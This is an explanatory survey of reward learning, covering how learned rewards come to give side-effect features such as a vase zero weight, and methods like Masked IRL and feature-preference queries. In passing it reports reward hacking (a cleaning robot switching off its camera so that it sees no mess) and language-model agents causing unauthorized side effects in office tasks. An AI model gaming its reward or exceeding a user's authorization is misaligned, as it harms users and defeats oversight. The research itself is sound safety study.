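# Reward learning that ignores task-irrelevant features, and indifference to side effects

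## Rewards, features and side effects

Reward learning is a family of methods for working out what people want a machine to do. Engineers collect evidence from people, such as demonstrations of a task, choices between two attempts at it, or written instructions. They then use that evidence to fit a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. An agent, which may be a robot or software, acts to maximize the total of these numbers. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. If the learned reward covers only the task, the agent can complete it but has no reason to leave the rest of the room or hard drive unchanged.

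### Agents that maximize a weighted sum

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state s, a description of the whole situation (where the robot stands, whether the vase is in one piece), and takes an action a. The action leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

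Much of the work on side effects also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ·f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

A feature is a measurable property of the state, f(s) is the list of feature values, and θ is the list of their weights. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this form for a robot crossing a room, where the features are the number of broken vases, whether the robot is standing on a carpet, and which door it has reached. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses it for highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive but did not believe they could write down the weights, which is the reason to learn θ from people.

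Abbeel and Ng also relied on the fact that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of each feature's discounted total over the whole run. Suppose a robot can reach a door in four steps by going through a vase or in six by going around it. The run ends at the door, being at the door has weight 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot goes through the vase, the vase breaks at step two and counts as broken in every state from then on.

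| Route | Door, discounted total | Broken vase, discounted total | Value if vase weight is 0 | Value if −0.05 | Value if −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 0.656 | 2.195 | 0.656 | 0.546 | 0.437 |
| Around the vase | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The robot goes through the vase when the weight is zero, which saves it only two steps, and goes around it when the weight is −0.1. Its skill and its knowledge of vases are the same in every column.

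### Where the weights come from

Different kinds of human evidence turn out to have much the same form. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still work with the linear reward, and they read four kinds of feedback as preferences between courses of action. In a comparison, a person looks at two and picks one. A demonstration counts as a preference for the path shown over the alternatives. A correction ranks the changed path above the original, and an emergency stop ranks staying put above carrying on. For a comparison, the probability that the person picks path A over path B is

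P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

where R is the total reward of a path and β measures how reliably people pick the better one. As β grows, every piece of feedback comes down to an inequality, θ·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0, in which Φ stands for discounted feature totals like those in the table. A feature with the same total on both paths drops out of the inequality, which is one way for a weight to end up at zero.

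Instructions can name the relevant feature directly. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug. A demonstration that curves around a laptop could mean that the person wants the mug away from the laptop, wants it close to the human, or simply likes curved paths. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" makes clear that the first explanation is correct. In their simulations, each preference gives each of five features a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, where zero means that the feature is irrelevant to that person.

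In a learned reward, though, a zero may mean only that nobody supplied any evidence. Much of the later disagreement arises because the two kinds of zero are indistinguishable once they are in the sum.

Rewards for language models are computed in a related way. In the standard method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers train a language model to score answers, using pairs in which one answer was chosen and the other rejected. To produce the score, they often add a small linear layer on top of the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes from the text. The score is then still a weighted sum, but the features are whatever the network has learned to compute, so engineers can't look up the vase in a list of named features.

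### What counts as a side effect

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that illustrate the distinction. If an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible and a vase stands on the shortest path, breaking the vase is a side effect. An agent making an omelette has to break some eggs, so breaking them is not a side effect.

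Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the agent has to break the eggs to make an omelette and can reach B without breaking the vase. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette even when someone wants one.

The word "unnecessary" is imprecise. If it is taken literally, an agent told to cross as quickly as possible does need to break the vase, since walking around it takes longer. Krakovna and colleagues accept a little extra time to keep the vase intact, as most people would, but the definition leaves the acceptable amount to judgment.

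To work out what an agent changed, one also needs to estimate what would have happened without it. Simulated worlds usually have an action for this, the no-op, which means doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Outside a simulation, it is less clear what should count as doing nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, where suddenly stopping may be quite harmful.

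The term "side effects" has since spread from toy environments to office software. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, states that an assistant should minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones". Its examples include deleting files on a user's computer, sending emails and expanding access permissions. This usage is looser than Krakovna's, because the examples also include buying tickets, which is a necessary part of the task when a user asks an assistant to book a flight.

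### The worry about indifference

The standard statement of the problem comes from Amodei and colleagues, whose example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer is likely to anticipate every side effect. More generally, they wrote, an objective that focuses on one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent that optimizes it might then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task, as the robot in the table does for an advantage of two steps.

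They had in mind objectives that a designer writes by hand. Shah and colleagues explain that people easily forget to include preferences about the vase because the room already satisfies them. People can also leave these preferences out of the evidence they give a robot, because someone showing it the way to the door is thinking about the door rather than the vase.

Amodei and colleagues distinguished side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent gets reward without doing the job, as when a cleaning robot switches off its camera so that it sees no mess. An agent that causes side effects often does get the job done, which makes the damage easier to miss. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) similarly notes that side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically difficult to identify at design time.

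Amodei and colleagues argued that unplanned changes are more likely to make things worse than better, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking. That seems right for a tidy office. But the argument only holds on average, and it is weaker where nobody chose the present state of things.

### The frame problem

Amodei and colleagues remarked in a footnote that all this seems related to the frame problem, a difficulty from the early days of AI, when researchers wanted to describe actions in logical formulas and have a program deduce what is true afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example. In one formula, painting an object gives it a new colour, and in another, moving an object gives it a new position. A red object is in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Any person would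 conclude that a blue object is now in the garden, but the formulas yield only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action does not change, for example that moving an object does not affect its colour and painting it does not affect its position. With M actions and N properties, this requires almost M × N extra formulas. Logicians looked for a default to replace them, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Formalising this default took a lot of work because classical logic is poorly suited to rules with an open-ended list of exceptions, but the technical problem is now more or less solved.

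Shah and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. A reward tends to specify the task and omit the "frame properties", the things that should stay as they are. The analogy is a good one as far as the length of the list of unchanged things goes, but the logicians' solution does not carry over. Inertia is a default about facts, and it helps a robot predict that a vase nobody touches will stay whole. A robot that correctly predicts the vase will shatter under its wheels still has no reason to steer around it if broken vases have a weight of zero. The reward lacks a default about value, except in the sense that a weighted sum gives no value to anything left out.

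The philosopher Jerry Fodor found another problem that does carry over. Whether "most things stay the same" is true depends on which properties one counts. In his deliberately silly example, a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes every particle in the universe. Amodei and colleagues met a practical version of this problem when they considered measuring how much an agent changes its environment. A spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the engineer represents the state.

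### Zero weight, damage and people who mind

When someone complains that a reward ignores the vase, they may mean that the reward gives the vase no weight, that the agent breaks the vase, or that people mind the breakage. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a small test world that scores side effects separately from reward. The agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, so the reward ignores where the box ends up. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent could push it back from there. A second score, the performance function, represents what humans want and is hidden from the agent. It subtracts 10 points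 if the box ends up in a corner.

Zero weight need not lead to damage. Krakovna and colleagues have a test world in which a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent heads for a goal square. The reward leaves the sushi out. The agent can get to the goal just as fast without touching the dish, and an ordinary agent does well there. (The agents that took the customer's sushi away had a badly chosen impact penalty, a deduction for changing the world.)

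A robot that causes damage does not necessarily give that damage zero weight either. In the table above, the robot with a vase weight of −0.05 still breaks the vase, because the penalty is too small to make the detour worthwhile. A robot can also slip and scratch the wall.

People may not mind a side effect. In Shah and colleagues' room, the robot is free to walk over the carpet, and only the vase matters. Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for what people really care about, which is avoiding harm to others, and noted that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. A robot can't tell whether people mind a change just by detecting it. Its sensors may register the scratch on the wall even though nothing in its program marks scratches as bad.

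*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the requested goal. These figures measure damage, using the limits of the user's authorization as a proxy for what people mind, but they don't show whether any reward gave the affected features a weight of zero.

There are four main views on what to do about features that the reward gives no weight. The first is that a learner should ignore whatever the task does not need. The second is that the agent should be penalized for destroying options. The third, from Shah and colleagues, is that the agent should infer what people want preserved. The fourth is that it should stay uncertain about untested features and ask about them. Supporters of these views disagree about whether indifference causes damage in practice,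 whether anyone can define caution without knowing what people value, and whether language-model agents learn caution from their broad training.

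## How a learned reward comes to give a feature no weight

The example of the robot and the door assumed a weight for the broken vase. When an engineer instead fits the weights to human evidence, the vase's weight can come out as zero even though nobody decided that vases are unimportant. Engineers can also deliberately train a reward to ignore chosen features, but most of the zero weights described below are unintended.

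### Features missing from the list

The simplest way for a learned reward to give the vase no weight is for the robot to have no feature for it, so the weighted sum has no term for the vase. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes choosing features as a truncation, in which the designer keeps a few of the infinitely many functions of the state that could make up a reward. The robot can then learn only rewards that those few can express, however much someone teaches it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, treats this as the normal case, because features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about".

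A person who tries to teach a robot a feature it lacks may end up teaching it a correlated one instead. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), people showed a robot arm how to stay away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance to the person, but it had a correlated one for distance to a laptop, so it learned to stay away from the laptop. If someone then put the laptop away, the learned reward would not penalize the arm for getting close to the person.

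### Comparisons in which the vase never changes

A robot that does have a vase feature still needs evidence about it. Take the comparison model from the previous section, set the reliability β to 1, and write Δf for the feature totals of path A minus those of path B. The model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·Δf))

The product θ·Δf has one term for each feature. Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of paths and the vase stays whole on both paths every time. Then Δf for the vase is zero in every pair, so its term vanishes and the model gives the observed choices the same probability whether the vase's weight is 0, −5 or +5. The likelihood is flat in that weight, and none of the 10,000 pairs adds information about it. The same happens if the vase breaks on both paths.

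The vase's weight then depends entirely on the prior, the assumption the engineer made about the weights before seeing any data. Common priors centre on zero, so the vase gets a weight of zero. An engineer who centred the prior on −1 would get −1 from the same 10,000 comparisons. Without a prior, the weight stays at whatever value the optimizer started with, such as 0.03.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a robot and a rug. The reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching a goal. A person is shown a path across the rug and a path around it, and picks the path around it. Taken as a strict constraint, that choice rules out every reward in which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal's weight, because both paths reach the goal. A demonstration rules out more rewards, because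 some of the paths the person could have shown never reach the goal. But if no path in that room could break a vase, a demonstration there gives no evidence about how much vases matter.

### Differences that people overlook

People comparing two paths may also fail to notice that the paths differ in what happens to the vase. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) adds an attention multiplier β to each comparison, so that people respond to β·Δ, where Δ is the difference in reward they would see if they looked carefully. (The full model also has a term for habits, such as favoring whichever answer comes first.) When people split evenly between two options, either Δ or β may be close to zero. The standard model does not allow for low attention, so it treats an unnoticed difference as a small one.

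Collecting more answers can help, but the number needed rises steeply as β falls. If the true difference is 1 and the engineer wants at most a 5% chance of error about which option is better, Xing's lower bound is 4 answers when β is 1 and 325 when β is 0.1. No number is enough when β is zero. If β is unknown, the answers determine only the product of attention and value, and neither a bigger reward model nor a different prior can separate the two.

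Demonstrations have the same weakness. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot then reliably keeps the cup upright but passes too close to the laptop. When the person pays almost no attention to a feature, any weight on it explains the demonstrations equally well.

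People hold the features they care about fairly steady from one demonstration to the next, so Merker and colleagues look for features that vary a lot, which are the ones the person didn't control. But features that don't matter also vary a lot, so the demonstrations alone can't show which of the uncontrolled features matter. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model filter out features that seem irrelevant to the task, and the robot asks for new demonstrations about the rest.

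### Penalties that turn weak evidence into zero

Even when people notice the vase and prefer it whole, the vase feature can get a weight of exactly zero if the engineer adds an L1 penalty. This penalty is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, and it favors sparse rewards (ones with few non-zero weights).

Giving irrelevant features no weight can make the learned reward more accurate for the same number of comparisons. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, point out that someone choosing a smartphone may care about the price, the camera and the interface design but hardly at all about where the factory is. If only k of d features matter, the best achievable error after n comparisons falls from the order of d/n to the order of k·log(d/k)/n. With 100 relevant features out of 2,048, the error is about a seventh as large, ignoring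 constants.

A small example shows what the penalty does to the vase. In each of n comparisons, path A leaves the vase whole, path B breaks it, and the paths are otherwise the same. People always pick A. The feature is the number of broken vases, so Δf is −1, and with an L1 penalty of 1 the fitted weight θ is the one that minimizes

n·ln(1 + exp(θ)) + |θ|

At θ = 0 the model gives each option a probability of 0.5, so each comparison contributes a gradient of 0.5 that pushes the weight down. The penalty opposes this with a gradient of 1. One comparison gives a total of 0.5 and two give 1, neither of which exceeds the penalty's gradient, so the weight stays at exactly 0. Three comparisons give 1.5, so the weight falls until 3/(1 + exp(−θ)) = 1, which gives θ = −ln 2, or about −0.69.

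The last column below shows the weight under a squared penalty, θ²/2, which is also common.

| Comparisons, all favoring the whole vase | Pull at zero | Weight with L1 penalty | Weight with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.69 | −0.88 |
| 10 | 5.0 | −2.20 | −1.63 |

If the door keeps its weight of 1, the robot in the earlier example takes the detour once the vase's weight is below about −0.057. With the L1 penalty, it drives through the vase after two objections and goes around it after three. With the squared penalty, one objection is enough. A mistaken answer offsets a correct one, so three answers for the whole vase and one for the broken one leave a pull of 1.0, and the L1 penalty returns the vase's weight to 0.

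In practice the penalty usually shrinks as data accumulate. In one set of experiments, Yao and colleagues averaged the loss over the n comparisons and set the penalty to 0.5/√n. Under that rule, a vase like the one above gets a non-zero weight only if it differs in more than √n of the comparisons, which means at least 29 out of 800 or 57 out of 3,200. If it differs in one comparison in a hundred, its weight is exactly zero until there are more than 10,000 comparisons. This matters for side effects because the accidents people would object to are often rare in the data.

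The experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose final layer supplies 2,048 features. About 4.5% of the weights (roughly 92) were non-zero with 800 comparisons of chatbot answers, and about 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. So at least 60 features that had zero weight in the smaller sample got a non-zero weight with more data. The penalty improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%, but these changes make it hard to read a zero in the smaller sample as a finding that people don't care about that feature.

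Good accuracy is also weak evidence that the learned weight on the vase is right. The theory in the same paper measures error only along the differences between the options people compared. If no pair differs in the vase, even a completely wrong weight on it adds nothing to the error.

### Three meanings of zero

A weight of zero can mean that people judged the feature irrelevant, that nobody tested it properly, or that the robot doesn't represent it.

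| Meaning | Example | What the evidence looks like | What would change the zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged irrelevant | People don't mind whether the robot crosses the carpet | The feature varies, people notice, and their choices don't depend on it | Nothing, unless people change their minds |
| Never tested | The vase is whole in every pair | The feature never varies, varies too rarely, or goes unnoticed | Comparisons that differ in the vase and draw attention to it |
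| Not represented | The robot has no vase feature | The vase may break in plain view, but the robot records no number for it | A new feature |

In every row of the table, the reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so these cases can't be told apart from the reward function alone. An agent that maximizes this reward treats the vase exactly as it treats the carpet. To tell the cases apart, an engineer needs other information, such as the original comparisons, the list of features or a record of how confident the learner is in each weight.

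Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep such a record in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up to their work on demonstrations. Their robot represents its belief about each weight as a bell curve. For features irrelevant to the task, the curve starts narrow, with a mean of zero. For features that the person taught badly, the mean is also zero but the curve is completely flat, so the robot treats every value as equally plausible. This difference has no effect if the robot picks a path using only the means, as it does when the researchers score it. The fourth view, which adds uncertainty and sometimes risk aversion, is largely about using that difference.

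The record can also be wrong. In the simulations, the robot sometimes classified a well-taught feature as badly taught and reset its mean to zero. It then chose worse paths until new comparisons restored the lost information.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

More generally, Ng and Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions makes any given behavior optimal. In the extreme case, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behavior optimal, so it fits whatever the expert does. In these first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell chose among the candidates partly by preferring rewards that clearly separate the expert's behavior from the alternatives, and partly by adding an L1 penalty, which gives most states zero reward.

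Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable if even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a set of values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out that set for rewards learned from the main kinds of evidence. Two rewards are in the same set if they would produce the same evidence, and a learner could end up with either.

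In this analysis, comparisons determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment if people compare every possible fragment of a path, over and over, with the random errors that the comparison model assumes. So a robot could in principle learn about vases from comparisons. Real datasets fall far short of that coverage, however, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the behavior that the comparisons cover.

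If people compare only complete runs from the starting point, their comparisons can't determine the reward for steps that no run can reach. They also can't reveal potential shaping, which adds and subtracts amounts that cancel out over a whole run. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a reward function subtracts 0.9 when the vase breaks, then adds 0.1 at every later step forever. Discounted to the moment the vase breaks, the later additions total exactly 0.9. The reward function appears to penalize breaking the vase, but the break has no net effect on the total reward for the run.

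Demonstrations by a perfect expert leave more of the reward undetermined. In states the expert never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's route worthwhile. If the vase stands in a far corner and the expert walks straight to the door, the vase's weight could be very negative, zero, or slightly positive. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where potential shaping and the reward in unvisited states are again undetermined.

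This need not cause problems while the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of evidence are enough to find the best behavior in that environment, because the reward functions that fit the evidence all lead to the same best behavior there. For example, a robot trained in a room without vases can do no harm in that room by ignoring vases. Problems start when the robot is moved to an environment with very different reachable states, where the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others. An L1 penalty is one such bias, and it gives vases a weight of zero if the training data never tested them.

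The obvious remedy is to collect evidence in more than one environment, such as one where the vase is in the expert's way. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure how much a small change in the reward changes the best behavior in an environment. Where the behavior doesn't change, only demonstrations in another environment can help. Their algorithm picks the environment in which the next demonstration should be most informative. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn equally transferable rewards. It can only choose from the environments it is given, so someone still has to include one with a vase.

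Their main results also assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that if the learner doesn't know how rational the person is, extra environments do not remove the ambiguity. Someone who knocks over vases may not care about them or may be clumsy. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), conclude that eliminating all the ambiguity is unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. That seems right to me about rewards in general, but it doesn't mean that the weight of a particular feature can't be learned. If an engineer has thought of the vase, a few good comparisons may be enough to learn its weight.

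### Testing a reward by changing one feature

An engineer can test a learned reward for indifference by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed. For example, the engineer can compare the reward for a state with a whole vase to the reward for the same state with the vase broken. If the reward is a weighted sum, the difference is the vase's weight times the change in the feature, so one pair of states is enough to show whether the weight is zero. A neural network's reward may depend on the vase in some situations and not in others, so the engineer has to repeat the test in many situations.

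The change has to be made to the raw input, such as the camera image, not only to the list of features. Otherwise the test can't detect a vase that the robot doesn't represent.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, ran tests of this kind on small networks. In one simulated world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching and covering a goal block, and a network learned to predict the reward from images taken before and after each step. The network predicted well, but it still returned about 1 when the researchers edited the goal out of the images, and about 0 when they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two. It had learned to detect whether a goal was visible after the step and largely ignored the agent's position. In the Atari game Seaquest, they blurred parts of the screen and found that the learned reward depended most consistently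 on the score display. The score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network could predict the reward with little information from the rest of the screen.

However, a change in the reward doesn't always change behavior. Agents trained on the faulty goal reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a world with two goals, where the faulty reward's values were far from correct. Potential shaping can make the test misleading in the same way. In the example above, testing only the step in which the vase breaks shows a penalty of 0.9, although breaking it doesn't change the total reward over the whole run. It is safer to compare total rewards over complete runs that start in the same state and differ only in what happens to the vase.

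Holding everything else fixed can be hard too. A broken vase leaves shards on the floor and water on the carpet, and if the engineer adds those to the edited scene, a change in the reward may come from the puddle rather than the broken vase. When the test finds a zero, it can't show which of the three meanings applies. To find out, the engineer has to check whether the robot has the feature at all, then count the comparisons in which the feature differed and check whether people were paying attention.

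## First view: ignore what the task does not need

On the first view, most of the zeros in a learned reward are right. A robot that hands someone a mug can sense the position of every object on the table and the angle of every joint in its arm, but hardly any of this affects how the person wants to receive the mug. A learner that can use all of this information will find patterns that hold only by accident in a small set of demonstrations. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* that a learner must identify the relevant features before it learns how they enter the reward.

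Sparse rewards also need fewer comparisons, as the previous section explained, and supporters of this view make a safety argument too. An accidental correlation does little harm while a reward model only ranks paths people have already produced, but it can do a lot once an agent starts to maximize the reward.

### Accidental correlations

A learner suffers from causal confusion when it relies on a feature that merely correlates with what people want. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in simulated robot tasks, including moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program supplied the preferences by comparing paths under a known true reward, so the researchers knew what the learner should have found. They fitted a neural network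 to 52,326 comparisons per task, then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked new pairs of paths almost perfectly but still produced poor behavior. The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast movement and high reward occurred together slightly more often than chance, so the network gave speed a small positive value. An agent that maximizes reward can spin much faster than any arm in the data, so this small value adds up to a large reward. The learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 points and the arm trained on the true reward 3.4. A test on new comparisons can't reveal this problem because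 the new paths resemble those in the training data.

The true reward for reaching does not depend on joint angles or joint speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features from the network's input, performance improved greatly, and it got worse as they left more of them in. This is probably the best early evidence for the first view.

Removing distractors did not help with feeding, though. Most paths in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was always good, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. It had learned the wrong thing about a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In the scratching task, the agent kept failing even without distractors, and performance improved a lot only when the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched.

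Causal confusion still occurs in recent work. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models to prefer a robot that handles the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. When the colors were swapped, the accuracy of a standard model using camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, so it usually favored the wrong cube. The researchers also attached a reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") and trained the model to explain the choice by that reason. A model trained with reasons on four tasks at once was 96.0% accurate after the swap. Part of the gain came from the variety of tasks, since the larger cube was blue in some of them, but training on the four tasks without reasons gave only 53.3%.

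### Masked IRL, step by step

Tien and colleagues knew which features were distractors because they had the true reward. Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues used for the mug handover, uses a language model to guess which features are distractors. The state in that task is a list of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's gripper, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

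First, the language model takes the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and returns a mask m with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask has a 1 for each of the six numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and a 0 for the other 13.

Next, the training program checks whether the reward responds to anything marked 0. It takes a state s from a demonstration, adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to component j, and calls the result s⁽ʲ⁾. The masking loss is the average over demonstrations of

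L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where ℓ is the instruction. The factor (1 − m_j) drops the components that matter, so the loss is zero only if random changes to the others leave the reward exactly the same.

Finally, the program adds this to the usual loss for inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person as more likely to demonstrate a path τ the higher its total reward R:

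p(τ | ℓ) ∝ exp(R(τ | ℓ)), L_IRL = −Σ log p(τ | ℓ)

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

The number λ sets how much weight the mask gets relative to the demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the state components. Adding a random amount ε to component j changes the reward by w_j·ε, and ε averages one half, so the masking loss adds λ|w_j|/2 per state for each masked component. This is the L1 penalty from the previous section, applied only to the components the language model marked 0. The actual reward is a neural network, but roughly the same logic holds, and demonstrations can override the mask if they give strong enough support for using a masked component.

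A hard mask sets the irrelevant components to zero before the network sees them, so it can't be overridden. Hwang and colleagues compared their own masking method with hard masking and with a network that received the instruction but no mask. They tested both masking methods with the language model's masks and with correct masks taken from the simulated person's true preference.

The five features in the simulated preferences are the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature has a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The benchmark leaves out the combination with only zeros, so it has 242 preferences. The score was the win rate, which is how often the learned reward ranked the better of two new paths higher.

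Masked IRL outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Hard masking did well with correct masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially with more demonstrations, presumably because it discarded components that the demonstrations could have shown to matter. The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences on a real robot arm and measured how far the path chosen using each learned reward fell short of the best available path. The average shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59.4% smaller with correct masks.

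For side effects, the kind of mistake in a mask matters more than the average score, because a mistaken 0 trains the learner to disregard something the person cares about, while a needless 1 leaves it with a distractor. Given clear instructions, the language model kept every component that counted in the true preference, though about a fifth of what it kept was unnecessary. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed about 9% of the components that counted. Hwang and colleagues had another model clarify the vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. This improved the masks considerably overall, but the share of missed components rose to about 12%.

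The advantage also depends on how sparse people's preferences are. In an earlier workshop version, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu trained a separate reward model for each preference. Masking helped most when only one feature mattered, and the gain shrank as the number rose to five. If people have many unspoken preferences about their surroundings, the true reward depends on more features than the instruction suggests, and the case for masking is weaker.

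### Asking people which features matter

An engineer can also ask the person, instead of a language model, which features matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two mushrooms with six features, such as color, shape and weight. They also say which mushroom is better on individual features and describe which features mattered to their choice. The learner treats any feature they leave out as irrelevant.

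The learner then makes up new comparisons. Suppose someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its color and shape. The learner swaps the weights of the two mushrooms, keeps the answer the same, and adds the new pair to its data. If the person leaves four features unmentioned, one answer can yield up to 15 extra comparisons. If A is heavier in the original pair, it is lighter in the swapped pair. A is preferred in both, so the two pairs' effects on the coefficient for weight cancel when that coefficient is zero.

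In simulations and in a study with 36 people, this produced accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, most clearly when few features mattered. Describing the important features also did not significantly increase participants' frustration. Peng and colleagues noticed that when a person doesn't mention a feature, it might never matter, or it might just not matter in that choice. They adopted the second, more cautious interpretation and swapped only values that appeared in the pair being compared.

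The invented comparisons make it harder to tell later what a zero means. If nobody thought to mention a feature, the learner itself produced the evidence that people don't care about it. An engineer who counts the comparisons in which that feature varied will find plenty, all apparently showing indifference.

In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from a person's silence about a feature. Their learner combines a physical correction, such as a nudge of the steering wheel, with whatever the person says at the time. A language model marks the features that the remark concerns. The learner assumes that the weights of all other features are very close to their previous values, so a single correction hardly changes them. If someone tells a car to slow down near schools, the learner assumes that they accept the current lane position. This method reduced the error in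 the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of combining the two signals.

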